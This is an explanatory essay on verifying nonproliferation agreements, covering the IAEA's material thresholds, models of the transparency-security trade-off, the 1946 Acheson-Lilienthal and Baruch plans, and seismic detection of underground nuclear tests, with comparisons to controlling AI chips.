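# Monitoring the Spread of Nuclear Technology and AI: How Technology and Beliefs about Power Change What Must Be Verified

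## What monitoring proliferation means and what makes it hard

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to states or groups that did not have it. Governments have tried to stop the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of long-range missiles, and since the early 2020s the United States has tried to keep the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. The best-known of these efforts is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear power. Other arrangements are looser, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, in which supplier states agree among themselves what they will not sell.

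Every such arrangement depends on someone finding out whether the forbidden activity is happening. Monitoring means collecting information about what another party is doing, and verification means judging from that information whether the party keeps its commitments. That judgement is partly political, because no monitoring is perfect and a government must decide how much doubt it will accept. A government's verification demand is the access, certainty and speed of detection it insists on before it accepts a limit. Two governments with different demands can reach different verdicts from the same satellite photographs.

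Monitors look for signatures, which are observable signs of an activity, such as heat, power use, escaped particles, ground tremors or a run of odd purchases. An activity is generally harder to hide if it has a large footprint, meaning it needs a lot of floor area, electricity, equipment and staff. A state can detect some signatures with its own remote sensors, chiefly satellites, which diplomats call national technical means. For the rest, the monitored state has to cooperate by admitting inspectors, accepting cameras or handing over records.

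### The claim of 2024

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, the political scientists Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) name monitoring as one of the obstacles that every non-proliferation regime faces, along with slow erosion by excluded states and would-be sellers and the reluctance of great powers to enforce the rules against their friends. The severity of the monitoring problem, which they expect to change over time, depends on the current state of technology and on how states believe technological inputs translate into state power. They write that the proliferation of nuclear technologies and their inputs is "probably easier to monitor" than that of AI technologies, "with the possible but important exception of the chips themselves".

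These points take up only a few sentences of a long article, and the support for them is thin. On perceptions, the article cites only Logan's 2022 work on how states judge the nuclear balance, which is about warheads and not AI. It offers no case study or measurement to support the comparison between nuclear technology and AI. Nuclear monitoring is also less reliable than the comparison may suggest, since the article notes in a footnote that South Africa developed nuclear weapons entirely undetected.

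The chip exception has more arguments to support it. AI has three main inputs: algorithms, data and compute (the computing work used to train or run a model). Algorithms and data are easy to copy, share and steal, but compute needs physical machines. When Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote, the computing power for many frontier systems cost on the order of 100 million dollars, and few companies could provide it. Only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, made the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Chips also have to be shipped, so a ledger could follow each one from the factory to the data centre, or a tracker could report its location. But Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a regime restricting access to chips becomes difficult or impossible to build if the chips that ordinary economies rely on turn out to be good enough for advanced AI.

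Tracking goods that move between states is less invasive than tracking what a state does at home with goods it already has. This is one reason Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation is easier than limits on the great powers' own programmes. They also argue that cheating on non-proliferation matters less, because a tenth nuclear power upsets the existing balance much less than the first did.

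For the harder task of limiting the great powers themselves, they propose three questions that are useful for any case: how long it takes to discover a violation, how long the violator needs to get from the decision to cheat to the forbidden capability, and whether other states can disrupt the programme in the interval, by conventional force if necessary. The second of these is the breakout time, which is central to the long dispute over Iran's uranium. If inspectors take eight months to discover a violation, they succeed if breakout takes two years but fail if it takes six months. They add two political questions: whether a collapse of the regime would leave any major power worse off than before, and how states could get from the present situation to the regime.

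The wording of a rule affects how hard it is to monitor. A rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable uses of computing power leaves more room for cheating than one that bans every training run above a stated size, because under the second rule the monitor only has to measure the size of each run.

### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA has had to put figures on these questions to plan its inspections. Its unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the values in the 2022 edition of the agency's safeguards glossary, which are 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope). The figures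 allow for material lost in conversion and manufacture, and they are not critical masses (a critical mass is the least that sustains a chain reaction). For uranium below 20 per cent, the value is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a state would first have to enrich it further.

The agency pairs these quantities with timeliness goals, based on its estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The goals are usually one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for such material inside spent reactor fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The agency uses these goals to schedule inspections, but they do not guarantee that an inspector will catch a diversion in time or that anyone will act on the finding.

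*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, repeats an argument from an earlier Natural Resources Defense Council report that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should be cut by a factor of about eight. The new values would be roughly 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235. The dispute is about what a competent weapon designer can do with little material. If the lower values were adopted, inspectors would have to detect the loss of about an eighth as much material with the same scales and seals.

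### An illustration in numbers

A small invented model helps separate the effect of technology from the effect of beliefs. None of its numbers describes a real programme.

Suppose that monitors have a chance p of detecting a violation in any given month, and that there are n months in which a response would still work. If the months are independent, the chance of detection in time is

D = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

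With p = 0.10 and twelve months, D is 0.72. If the technology improves so that a cheat needs only four months, D falls to 0.34, even though the monitors are as good as before. To bring D back to 0.72, they would need p = 0.27, nearly three times the old monthly rate. A smaller footprint would also reduce D, by lowering p while n stays the same.

Whether 0.72 is enough depends on the state that has to live with the agreement. Let the agreement be worth B to it, let q be its estimate of the probability that the rival cheats, and let L be what undetected cheating would cost it. It can accept the agreement when the expected loss is no larger than the benefit:

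q(1 − D)L ≤ B.

If B = 5 and q = 0.2, a state that expects a loss of 50 from undetected cheating needs D to be at least 0.50. If it comes to believe that the technology decides wars and raises its estimate of the loss to 200, it needs D to be at least 0.875. Monitoring with D = 0.72 is then no longer good enough, although nothing in the rival's laboratories has changed.

Putting the two formulas together gives the monthly chance of detection that the monitors must achieve:

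| Time left for a response | Undetected cheating costs 50 | Undetected cheating costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 4 months | 0.16 | 0.41 |

With these numbers, a shift in belief that quadruples the stakes makes monitoring harder by exactly as much as a technical advance that cuts the response time to a third. If both happen, the monitors need about seven times their original monthly detection rate. Technology affects p and n, while beliefs affect q and L. When a government grows suspicious enough of its rival to double q, its demand for verification rises just as it would if it doubled its estimate of the damage.

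The model is heavily simplified. Detection chances are rarely independent from month to month. If inspectors do not know about a site in January, they probably do not know about it in June either, so waiting improves the chance of detection less than the formula implies. The model leaves out false alarms, yet a system that raised one in 2 per cent of months would have about a one-in-five chance of raising at least one in a year. It treats the rival's temptation as fixed, but good monitoring should deter some cheating and so lower q. It also assumes that a detected violation leads to a response, which depends on political will.

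The largest omission is that the model seems to let a state obtain whatever p it needs, such as 0.41, without difficulty or harm. In practice, when its own satellites and spies aren't enough, it has to ask another state for access, and granting access can harm that state.

### Telling military from civilian

How much access a monitor needs depends heavily on whether the forbidden activity looks different from permitted ones. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so calling one "dual use" is little help in predicting how hard it will be to control. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) replace the label with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. They judge it by physical appearance, whether the two uses share a development path, how states deploy the technology, and how fast a civilian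 version can become a military one. Integration is how widely the technology is spread through a state's armed forces and its civilian economy, which they judge by its range of uses and cost per unit.

Low distinguishability made German industry hard to inspect after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles limited arms manufacture, and an Allied commission had to check some 7,000 factories, many of which could make both military and commercial goods. Inspectors were told to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery meant for war material, but often they could not, because the same machine did both. One firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under the guise of railway development. The inspectors had to rely on repeated surprise visits, which Germany tolerated because it had lost the war. Most arms control cannot count on that condition.

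Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapon technologies in this way. Some changed character over time, which gave 29 episodes in all.

| Type of technology | Episodes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable and niche | 2 | long-range rockets after 1970, satellites before 1970 | agreements, with varied forms of monitoring |
| Indistinguishable and niche | 6 | nuclear technology, chemical technology | some agreements, narrow in scope or with intrusive inspection |
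| Distinguishable and integrated | 16 | warships, aircraft, artillery | many agreements, which relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Indistinguishable and integrated | 5 | cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 | almost none |

They call the last group a "dead zone". States there need a great deal of access to tell a violation from normal business, but giving it is also riskiest for them, because an inspector who examines one use of a ubiquitous technology learns about many others. The only agreement in that group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification provisions. Nuclear technology has the same detection problem, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. On this account, it can still be monitored because it is isolated from other technologies, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns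 very little about the country's tanks or car industry. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but only in nuclear technology, and they saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

These patterns come from few cases, with two episodes in the most favourable group and five in the least favourable, and the people who proposed the theory also coded the cases. Technologies that moved from one group to another provide more persuasive evidence. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. American intelligence had judged the year before that a programme of orbiting bombs would be extremely hard to conceal. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites had come into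 use in shipping, surveying and conventional warfare. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, and could not devise a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. According to a 1984 report to Congress, inspections might help in principle, but the risk from what they would disclose was unacceptable. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

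The 1967 Outer Space Treaty may also have succeeded because it forbade little that either superpower wanted. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that both had largely given up on putting weapons in space by the time they signed. In terms of the illustration, L was small, so almost any D would have been enough. Both explanations could be true, but this one weakens the inference that easy monitoring produced the treaty.

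The scheme's forecast for AI is bleak. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be indistinguishable from civilian AI, with any difference hidden in the code, and to spread through both armed forces and economies. They also rate some technologies that they left out of the dataset because these are not weapons in themselves. Among these, semiconductors and high-performance computers are both rated low in distinguishability and high in integration, the worst combination, which seems to contradict the chip exception.

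"Semiconductors" covers everything from washing-machine controllers to the processors in the largest data centres. The case for an exception concerns those processors, which are few, expensive and made by a small number of firms. One can count them without knowing what anybody computes on them. But Vaynman and Volpe measure how hard it is to tell a military use from a civilian one, and counting chips does not remove that difficulty. The exception is therefore more plausible for rules about who may own chips than for rules about what the owners may do with them.

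### The cost of access

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) gives the most exact treatment of access and its dangers. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals could often reach the same balance of power by agreement and keep the money. The usual explanation for why they don't, that each fears secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can open its territory until the other side is satisfied. Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why states so often refuse to do so.

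In their model one state, A, monitors another, B, which may secretly invest in arms. In each period the investment succeeds with probability λ, and A detects it with probability τ. Let S be the value that an agreement saves the two sides together, G what B gains from being newly armed compared with being caught, k the cost of the attempt, and δ the discount on future payoffs. An agreement that relies only on A's own intelligence is possible when

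δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is B's temptation, the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. The left side is what B stands to lose, because A withdraws the rewards of the agreement if it detects the investment or if the new weapon appears. The faster B can arm and the more the new arms would matter, the higher τ has to be. In Coe and Vaynman's nuclear example, the more proficient a state is in nuclear technology, the more closely others must watch it. They add that holding such a state to a hundred warheads takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, because cheating from zero shifts the balance of power more.

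If A's own intelligence falls short, B can raise τ by letting inspectors in. But inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may also learn where B's bases are, how weak its forces are or which officers are disloyal. This knowledge improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race, and past some point A would do better to exploit it than to keep the agreement. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, an agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough to keep B from cheating and low enough to keep B safe.

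If access gave away no secrets, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however fast B could arm and however slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, A would see B's breach at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without an agreement, having saved the cost of the race until then. This is in tension with Emery-Xu and colleagues' requirement that detection come early enough to stop the violation. How much early detection matters depends on what the complying state has given up in the meantime. If it has only refrained from spending, it can start again from where it stood, but if it has dismantled weapons or let a research team disperse, it may be worse off than if it had never signed, and the time left for a response then matters a great deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues' fourth question, about what happens when a regime unravels, concerns this danger.

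How severe the trade-off is depends on what is being controlled. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb, with a ban on turning freely available fissile material into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants. Weapon assembly is quick, small in scale and easy to pass off as work on conventional explosives. It could happen at any military base, so inspectors would need to enter many bases. The severity also depends on the state. A country with a free press and privately owned plants has fewer secrets for inspectors to come across than one where the army runs the factories and keeps the government in power.

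Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that general arms limits would have required because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained inferior. The agreements that succeeded covered the building of capital ships, which ordinary espionage could follow. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the dealings between Iraq and the United States after 1991 and in the Cold War, and calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all the world's arming in two centuries. That figure includes all arming in settings where the trade-off sometimes arose, not just the arming it caused.

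### Better sensors, better spies

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that only some improvements in sensors make agreements easier, and that the effect depends on how states use the sensors.

Sensors that work from outside a country's borders help, because another state's satellites will photograph a missile base with or without a treaty, so a treaty that relies on those photographs exposes nothing new. By April 2021, nearly 1,000 working satellites weighing less than about ten kilograms were in orbit. Companies and universities owned about four-fifths of them, and commercial customers could buy images with a resolution of 50 centimetres. Vaynman expects this to make agreements more likely, partly because a government can use commercial images to accuse another of cheating without revealing what its own spy satellites can do.

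Vaynman asks whether a monitored state can limit what instruments inside its territory collect and be sure that the limit holds. She calls this property demonstrable control. A fixed camera offers a high degree of it because both sides can agree on the camera's field of view and resolution. A human inspector offers less, because the host can choose the route and confiscate the inspector's notebook but cannot control where he looks or find out what he remembers. Drones also offer little control, since they can collect many kinds of data and their makers keep the details secret. She therefore expects drones to help agreements when they watch from outside the monitored state and to hinder agreements when they work as inspectors inside it.

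New technology also helps the monitored state keep secrets. If it makes violations easier to conceal, the other side will demand more access, but if it makes unrelated secrets easier to protect, the monitored state can allow more. The net effect can be hard to determine. Three-dimensional printing, for example, allows small, flexible production of forbidden parts, but the printers run on digital files and are often networked, so an intelligence service could hack them.

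AI fares worst of the four technologies that Vaynman assesses. It can help monitors by going through far more images and records than people can. But a state under inspection would not know what the other side's algorithms might infer from seemingly harmless data, and the other side would not want to explain its algorithms to reassure it. Unexpected errors would also make the findings harder to trust. She concludes that relying on AI would make agreements less likely, though this was a forecast made when no arms control regime explicitly used AI for monitoring. By her reasoning, instruments that both sides understand thoroughly, even outdated ones, are preferable to the most capable ones either side has.

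## The 1946 plans to control atomic energy

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had promised to seek international control of the technology. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January to negotiate the terms. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was its main scientific guide. Their study is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

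### How dangerous the bomb seemed

The consultants shared a belief common in Washington that the aggressor in a nuclear war would always win and that there was no defence. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes, traces this belief to two earlier reports by scientists on the bomb project. One of these, the Jeffries report, compared nuclear powers to two men in a room 100 feet square. If they have only their fists, the attacker has a slight advantage, but if each has a machine gun, the attacker is sure to win. If the belief is right, a state that misses a rival's secret bomb programme may lose everything. In the illustration above, increasing the loss from 200 to 2,000 raises the required chance of timely detection from 0.875 to 0.9875.

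Jacob Viner disputed this belief as early as November 1945. He argued that a country that dispersed and protected its forces could survive a small nuclear attack and strike back, and that fear of retaliation might prevent the attack. Nuclear Policy 101 agrees with Viner and concludes that American officials exaggerated the threat and so demanded too much verification. But his argument holds only if the victim has bombs to strike back with. Under an agreement that abolished bombs, the victim would have none, at least for some months, so demanding very strict verification made more sense for a disarmament plan than it would have among armed rivals.

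### Why inspection alone would not do

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started from the simplest plan, which was to ban the bomb, leave every country free to develop atomic power, and send inspectors. They unanimously rejected it because most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb. A reactor that produces heat also produces plutonium, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner meant to do with the plutonium.

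The consultants also doubted that an inspection agency could find and keep capable staff. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, perhaps even students. The consultants thought that able people would not want such dreary work. They also thought that an agency that did no research of its own would fall behind the people it was watching, and that a cheat might build a factory on a principle unknown to the inspectors.

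Their strongest objection was political. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start a secret programme itself, so distrust of the inspections would lead to more secret programmes for inspectors to find. The illustration above treats the rival's temptation to cheat as fixed, but under this objection it grows as confidence in the inspections falls.

The consultants did not show how they reached the figure of 300, and their verdict was sweeping. Nuclear Policy 101 points out that today's rules allow states to enrich uranium and separate plutonium themselves, subject to the kind of inspection that the consultants thought hopeless.

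### Owning the mines and the plants

The 1946 plans proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run every plant that made bomb material, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do other atomic work, such as running small research reactors, under licence.

This made the monitor's task much simpler. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, which Barnard and colleagues called a "red light". The monitor would not have to trace ore that states mined for peaceful purposes. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the plan used the law to make military activity distinguishable from peaceful activity, because the technology for the two did not clearly differ. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who want an international monopoly reconsidered for AI, say it would need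 less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty.

Someone would still have to look for hidden mines and plants. The consultants expected to need systematic inspection only for raw materials, but this would require giving the Authority's geologists a permanent right to resurvey any region. To get permission to enter other suspicious sites, the Authority might present its evidence to a body such as the International Court. The consultants thought that under these rules it should be impossible to hide a programme, from mine to bomb, that was large enough to be a threat. Elsewhere in the report, however, they would not rule out that a vast effort could be concealed.

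The plans also provided for a state openly seizing the plants on its soil. The Authority could not defend its plants against their host country, so it would spread plants and stockpiles among the nations. If one state seized those on its soil, its rivals could seize those on theirs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that the first state would then need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to influence a war. Other states would know of the seizure at once, so they would have all of that time to respond.

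This estimate is for a militarily important number of weapons, and a first bomb could come sooner. The IAEA now aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within a month, because a state could turn the plutonium into bomb parts in weeks. The consultants' longer interval depended on keeping stocks small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs.

### Uranium, denaturing and the Soviet timetable

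Control of the mines depended on geology. Barnard and colleagues wrote that uranium was fairly abundant but that rich deposits occurred only under very special conditions, so the Authority would have a limited area to survey. Few good sources were known at the time, notably Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo and Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, prospectors had found enough uranium by the 1950s to make control at the mine unworkable. The consultants had wanted arrangements that would stay valid for "the next decade or two", and control at the mine would have lasted about a decade at most.

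The Authority's plants would have been a second barrier. The consultants expected enrichment plants to remain enormous and use a great deal of power, like the works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They warned that this was "not a law of nature", and later enrichment methods did need smaller plants and less power.

The belief that uranium was scarce also shaped the 1946 plans for nuclear power. The planners expected reactors to run largely on plutonium made in the Authority's own plants, with about one kilowatt generated in a dangerous plant for every kilowatt in a safe one. Uranium turned out to be abundant, which weakened control at the mine but also reduced the need to circulate plutonium as fuel.

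Denaturing made the second kind of reactor safe. It means mixing bomb material with another isotope of the same element, so that the mixture still works as fuel but not readily as an explosive. Chemical methods cannot separate the two isotopes. The consultants estimated that a state might need two or three years to make a few bombs from the diverted fuel of one such reactor.

Twelve days after publishing the report, the government qualified this claim by releasing a statement from twelve bomb-project scientists, including Oppenheimer and one of the other consultants, in the State Department's press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The scientists estimated that building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, or months if the plants already existed. They also said that denatured material would still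 explode in some cases, though much less effectively.

Denaturing has held up better for uranium than for plutonium. Low-enriched uranium still has to go through an enrichment plant before anyone can make a bomb from it, so the protection depends on how well such plants are monitored. With plutonium, the denaturing isotopes release stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and spoil a simple bomb. Nuclear Policy 101 reports that better designs, which American tests proved in the late 1940s, overcame this problem, and that plutonium from power reactors can yield explosions of several kilotons or more. The reactors that the consultants would have licensed to states because their plutonium was denatured were therefore dangerous by the consultants' own standard. The consultants had predicted that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move, and wanted the Authority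 to do research so that it would notice.

On how long the American monopoly would last, Barnard and colleagues wrote only that the situation would change profoundly within "five to twenty years". Acheson's committee was more specific in its covering letter, which General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, also signed. It thought that the first American disclosures under the plan might save up to a year for a well-equipped country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. The committee called it "a matter of serious doubt" whether any country other than Britain or Canada could manage a five-year programme.

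The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years later. Its programme had begun during the war and, as Summerscales notes, was using secrets stolen from Los Alamos. Given that head start, the five-year figure was not far wrong. The larger error was to doubt that the Soviet Union could build a bomb at all. If American officials expected the monopoly to last ten years or more, they had little reason to hurry or to concede much for Soviet agreement.

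### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that it had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He kept the international authority but thought the consultants had been too vague about enforcement. He wanted penalties for listed violations, such as possessing a bomb, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu, 1972). Permanent members of the UN Security Council would not be able to veto these penalties.

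Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. He proposed that states first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons and then work out how to supervise it.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or controls them | Form of control left open |
| American bombs | Timing left to a later decision | Production ends and bombs go once the Authority is in place | Bombs go within three months of the ban, with control to follow |
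| Response to cheating | Other states act, alone or together | Penalties fixed in advance | National laws, with sanctions to be worked out |
| Security Council veto | No provision | None over penalties | Kept |

The veto clause did diplomatic damage and may have added little security. The consultants had counted on about a year's warning, during which threatened states could arm or go to war without asking the Security Council. A Council vote could not have forced a great power to give up a plant, but the Soviet government expected to be outvoted there.

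The order of the steps was a harder problem, because either plan would leave one country vulnerable for a time. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was building.

### The monopoly seen from each side

Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". To a Soviet official, this meant his country might stop its own programme, admit foreign geologists, and then face an armed America without a bomb of its own. The consultants acknowledged that other nations had no protection against the existing American plants except America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues' test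 is whether a collapse would leave any major power worse off than before. By that test, the plan was reassuring to the United States but not to the Soviet Union.

The bomb was also becoming more valuable to the United States. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and Wu writes that the country tried to use its possession of the bomb as a substitute for large numbers of troops. Truman would not give up the bomb without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build one. In July, Congress forbade sharing even industrial atomic information with other countries until it was satisfied that effective safeguards existed. Wu thinks such precautions may have made other governments doubt American promises to give up the monopoly.

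### Bad design or no common interest

Criticism of the plan's design starts with Baruch's changes. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version at once. Wu criticises the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet needs. Nuclear Policy 101 suggests that the sound parts of the report might have been considered more seriously without the demands for early inspection and an end to the veto, but it also says that Stalin might never have accepted any limit on getting a bomb.

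The two American plans differed less than this account implies. Acheson's committee had already insisted that the United States need not stop making bombs at the outset, and both plans required access to Soviet territory. In July 1946, Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The dispute went well beyond the veto, and in 1947 the two sides still disagreed about what strict international control required.

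Technical feasibility was not the main obstacle either. In the autumn of 1946 the UN commission's scientific committee found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was impossible, although it left politics aside and the Soviet member called the information incomplete. In December the full commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from this period, in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which voted against the commission's next report. In November 1949, two months after the Soviet test became public, the General Assembly suspended the talks.

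The stronger explanation is that the two governments had no common interest to verify. The Soviet Union wanted a bomb and was close to having one, while the United States would give up its own only after obtaining access that Moscow considered dangerous. But nobody tried offering the plan without the veto clause or with a more even order of steps, so bad design could also have contributed. Oppenheimer, who had reason to defend the original report, wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer", but that Americans should also ask why they had failed.

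Soviet leaders kept refusing intrusive inspection by Western countries for decades. According to Summerscales, the deadlock eventually broke because states could use satellites, seismometers and air sampling to monitor nuclear activities from a distance.

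## Detecting underground nuclear tests, 1958 to 2026

Governments have argued for almost seventy years about whether seismometers can detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests, and the instruments have improved greatly. Pressure for a ban grew after 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one man aboard. A ban would also make it harder for states to develop new weapons. Tests in the atmosphere or the sea were fairly easy to monitor, because their sound waves, radio waves or radioactive debris travel a long way. When a test is deep underground, the rock traps the debris, so distant instruments can detect only seismic waves, and earthquakes produce similar waves every day.

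### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

In 1958 seismologists had one accepted method for telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive, the P-wave, should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, the ground should drop first at some stations. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that the method proved very unreliable because background noise often hides the first movement.

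A better method compares P-waves, which travel through the Earth's deep interior, with surface waves, which travel along the ground. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong P-waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. Seismologists established this from 1963 onwards, too late for the first negotiations.

Magnitude measures the size of the waves on a logarithmic scale, so one extra unit means waves ten times larger. Yield is the energy of the explosion, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The conversion from one to the other depends on the place. Richards and Zavales give these formulas, with the yield Y in kilotons:

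Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Eastern Kazakhstan, the main Soviet test site: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A seismic magnitude of 4.75 indicates a yield of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan. The difference arises largely because hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*).

The table shows what experts thought each network could identify, not just detect. The last figure comes from Floyd (2026), who heads the organisation that runs today's network, and the others come from Richards and Zavales.

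| Date | Network | Explosions it could identify |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Existing stations | 90% of those of 20 kilotons or more |
| 1958 | 160 to 170 posts proposed at Geneva | 90% of those of 5 kilotons or more |
| 1959 | The same posts, reassessed after new American tests | 90% of those of about 20 kilotons or more |
| Late 1960s | About 125 standard stations around the world | Magnitude 4.5, or about 1 kiloton in Kazakhstan and 5 in Nevada |
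| 2026 | International Monitoring System | About 0.5 kilotons or more |

### Same data, different conclusions

Scientists from both blocs drew up the Geneva proposal at a Conference of Experts in the summer of 1958. They had seismic records of only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of 1.7 kilotons. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650. The conference settled on a British compromise, but even that network would have left between 20 (the Soviet estimate) and 100 (the American one) events unexplained each year. The West wanted every such event inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

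In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, and in January it told the Soviet delegation that the Geneva estimates had been too optimistic. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, testified that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China, would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true figure for those two countries was about zero. Romney's estimate was too high because he had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what the network could do.

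Scientists from the two sides met again in late 1959 to examine the new data. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) found from the transcripts that the scientists divided entirely by nationality. The Soviet scientists left out readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where waves arrive weakly, and the Americans kept them. For a one-kiloton explosion, the American formula gave a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gave 4.2. The Americans concluded that monitors would have to distinguish such an explosion from 25,000 earthquakes a year, while the Soviets put the number at 3,000.

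Barth found no evidence that either side argued in bad faith. The data were limited enough to support both interpretations, and each delegation preferred the one that suited its government. More tests and better stations later narrowed the disagreement.

### Muffled explosions

The Americans also brought to the 1959 talks a theory called cavity decoupling, according to which setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity could shrink its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Albert Latter, a physicist who opposed a test ban, presented the theory with Hans Bethe, who supported one. The Soviet scientists first replied that a cavity might strengthen the signal. They later accepted the theory but said nobody had shown it would work in practice. Soviet officials also asked why a country that wanted a treaty was studying ways to break it.

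Experiments with chemical explosives confirmed that muffling weakens signals, but suggested that the factor was below 300. An American government panel had already estimated that a cheat could probably make an explosion look about ten times smaller. In 1963 Romney still told Congress that muffling could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

Opponents of a ban used the largest figures and argued that any possible evasion made the treaty worthless. Supporters stressed how hard a hidden test would be to carry out and the consequences for a state caught doing it. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither side's standard followed from the science alone. The engineering evidence favoured the supporters. In 1962 the United States planned a muffled test of only 0.1 kilotons and expected the cavity to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without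 starting on the cavity, even though it did not need to keep the work secret.

### Three inspections or seven

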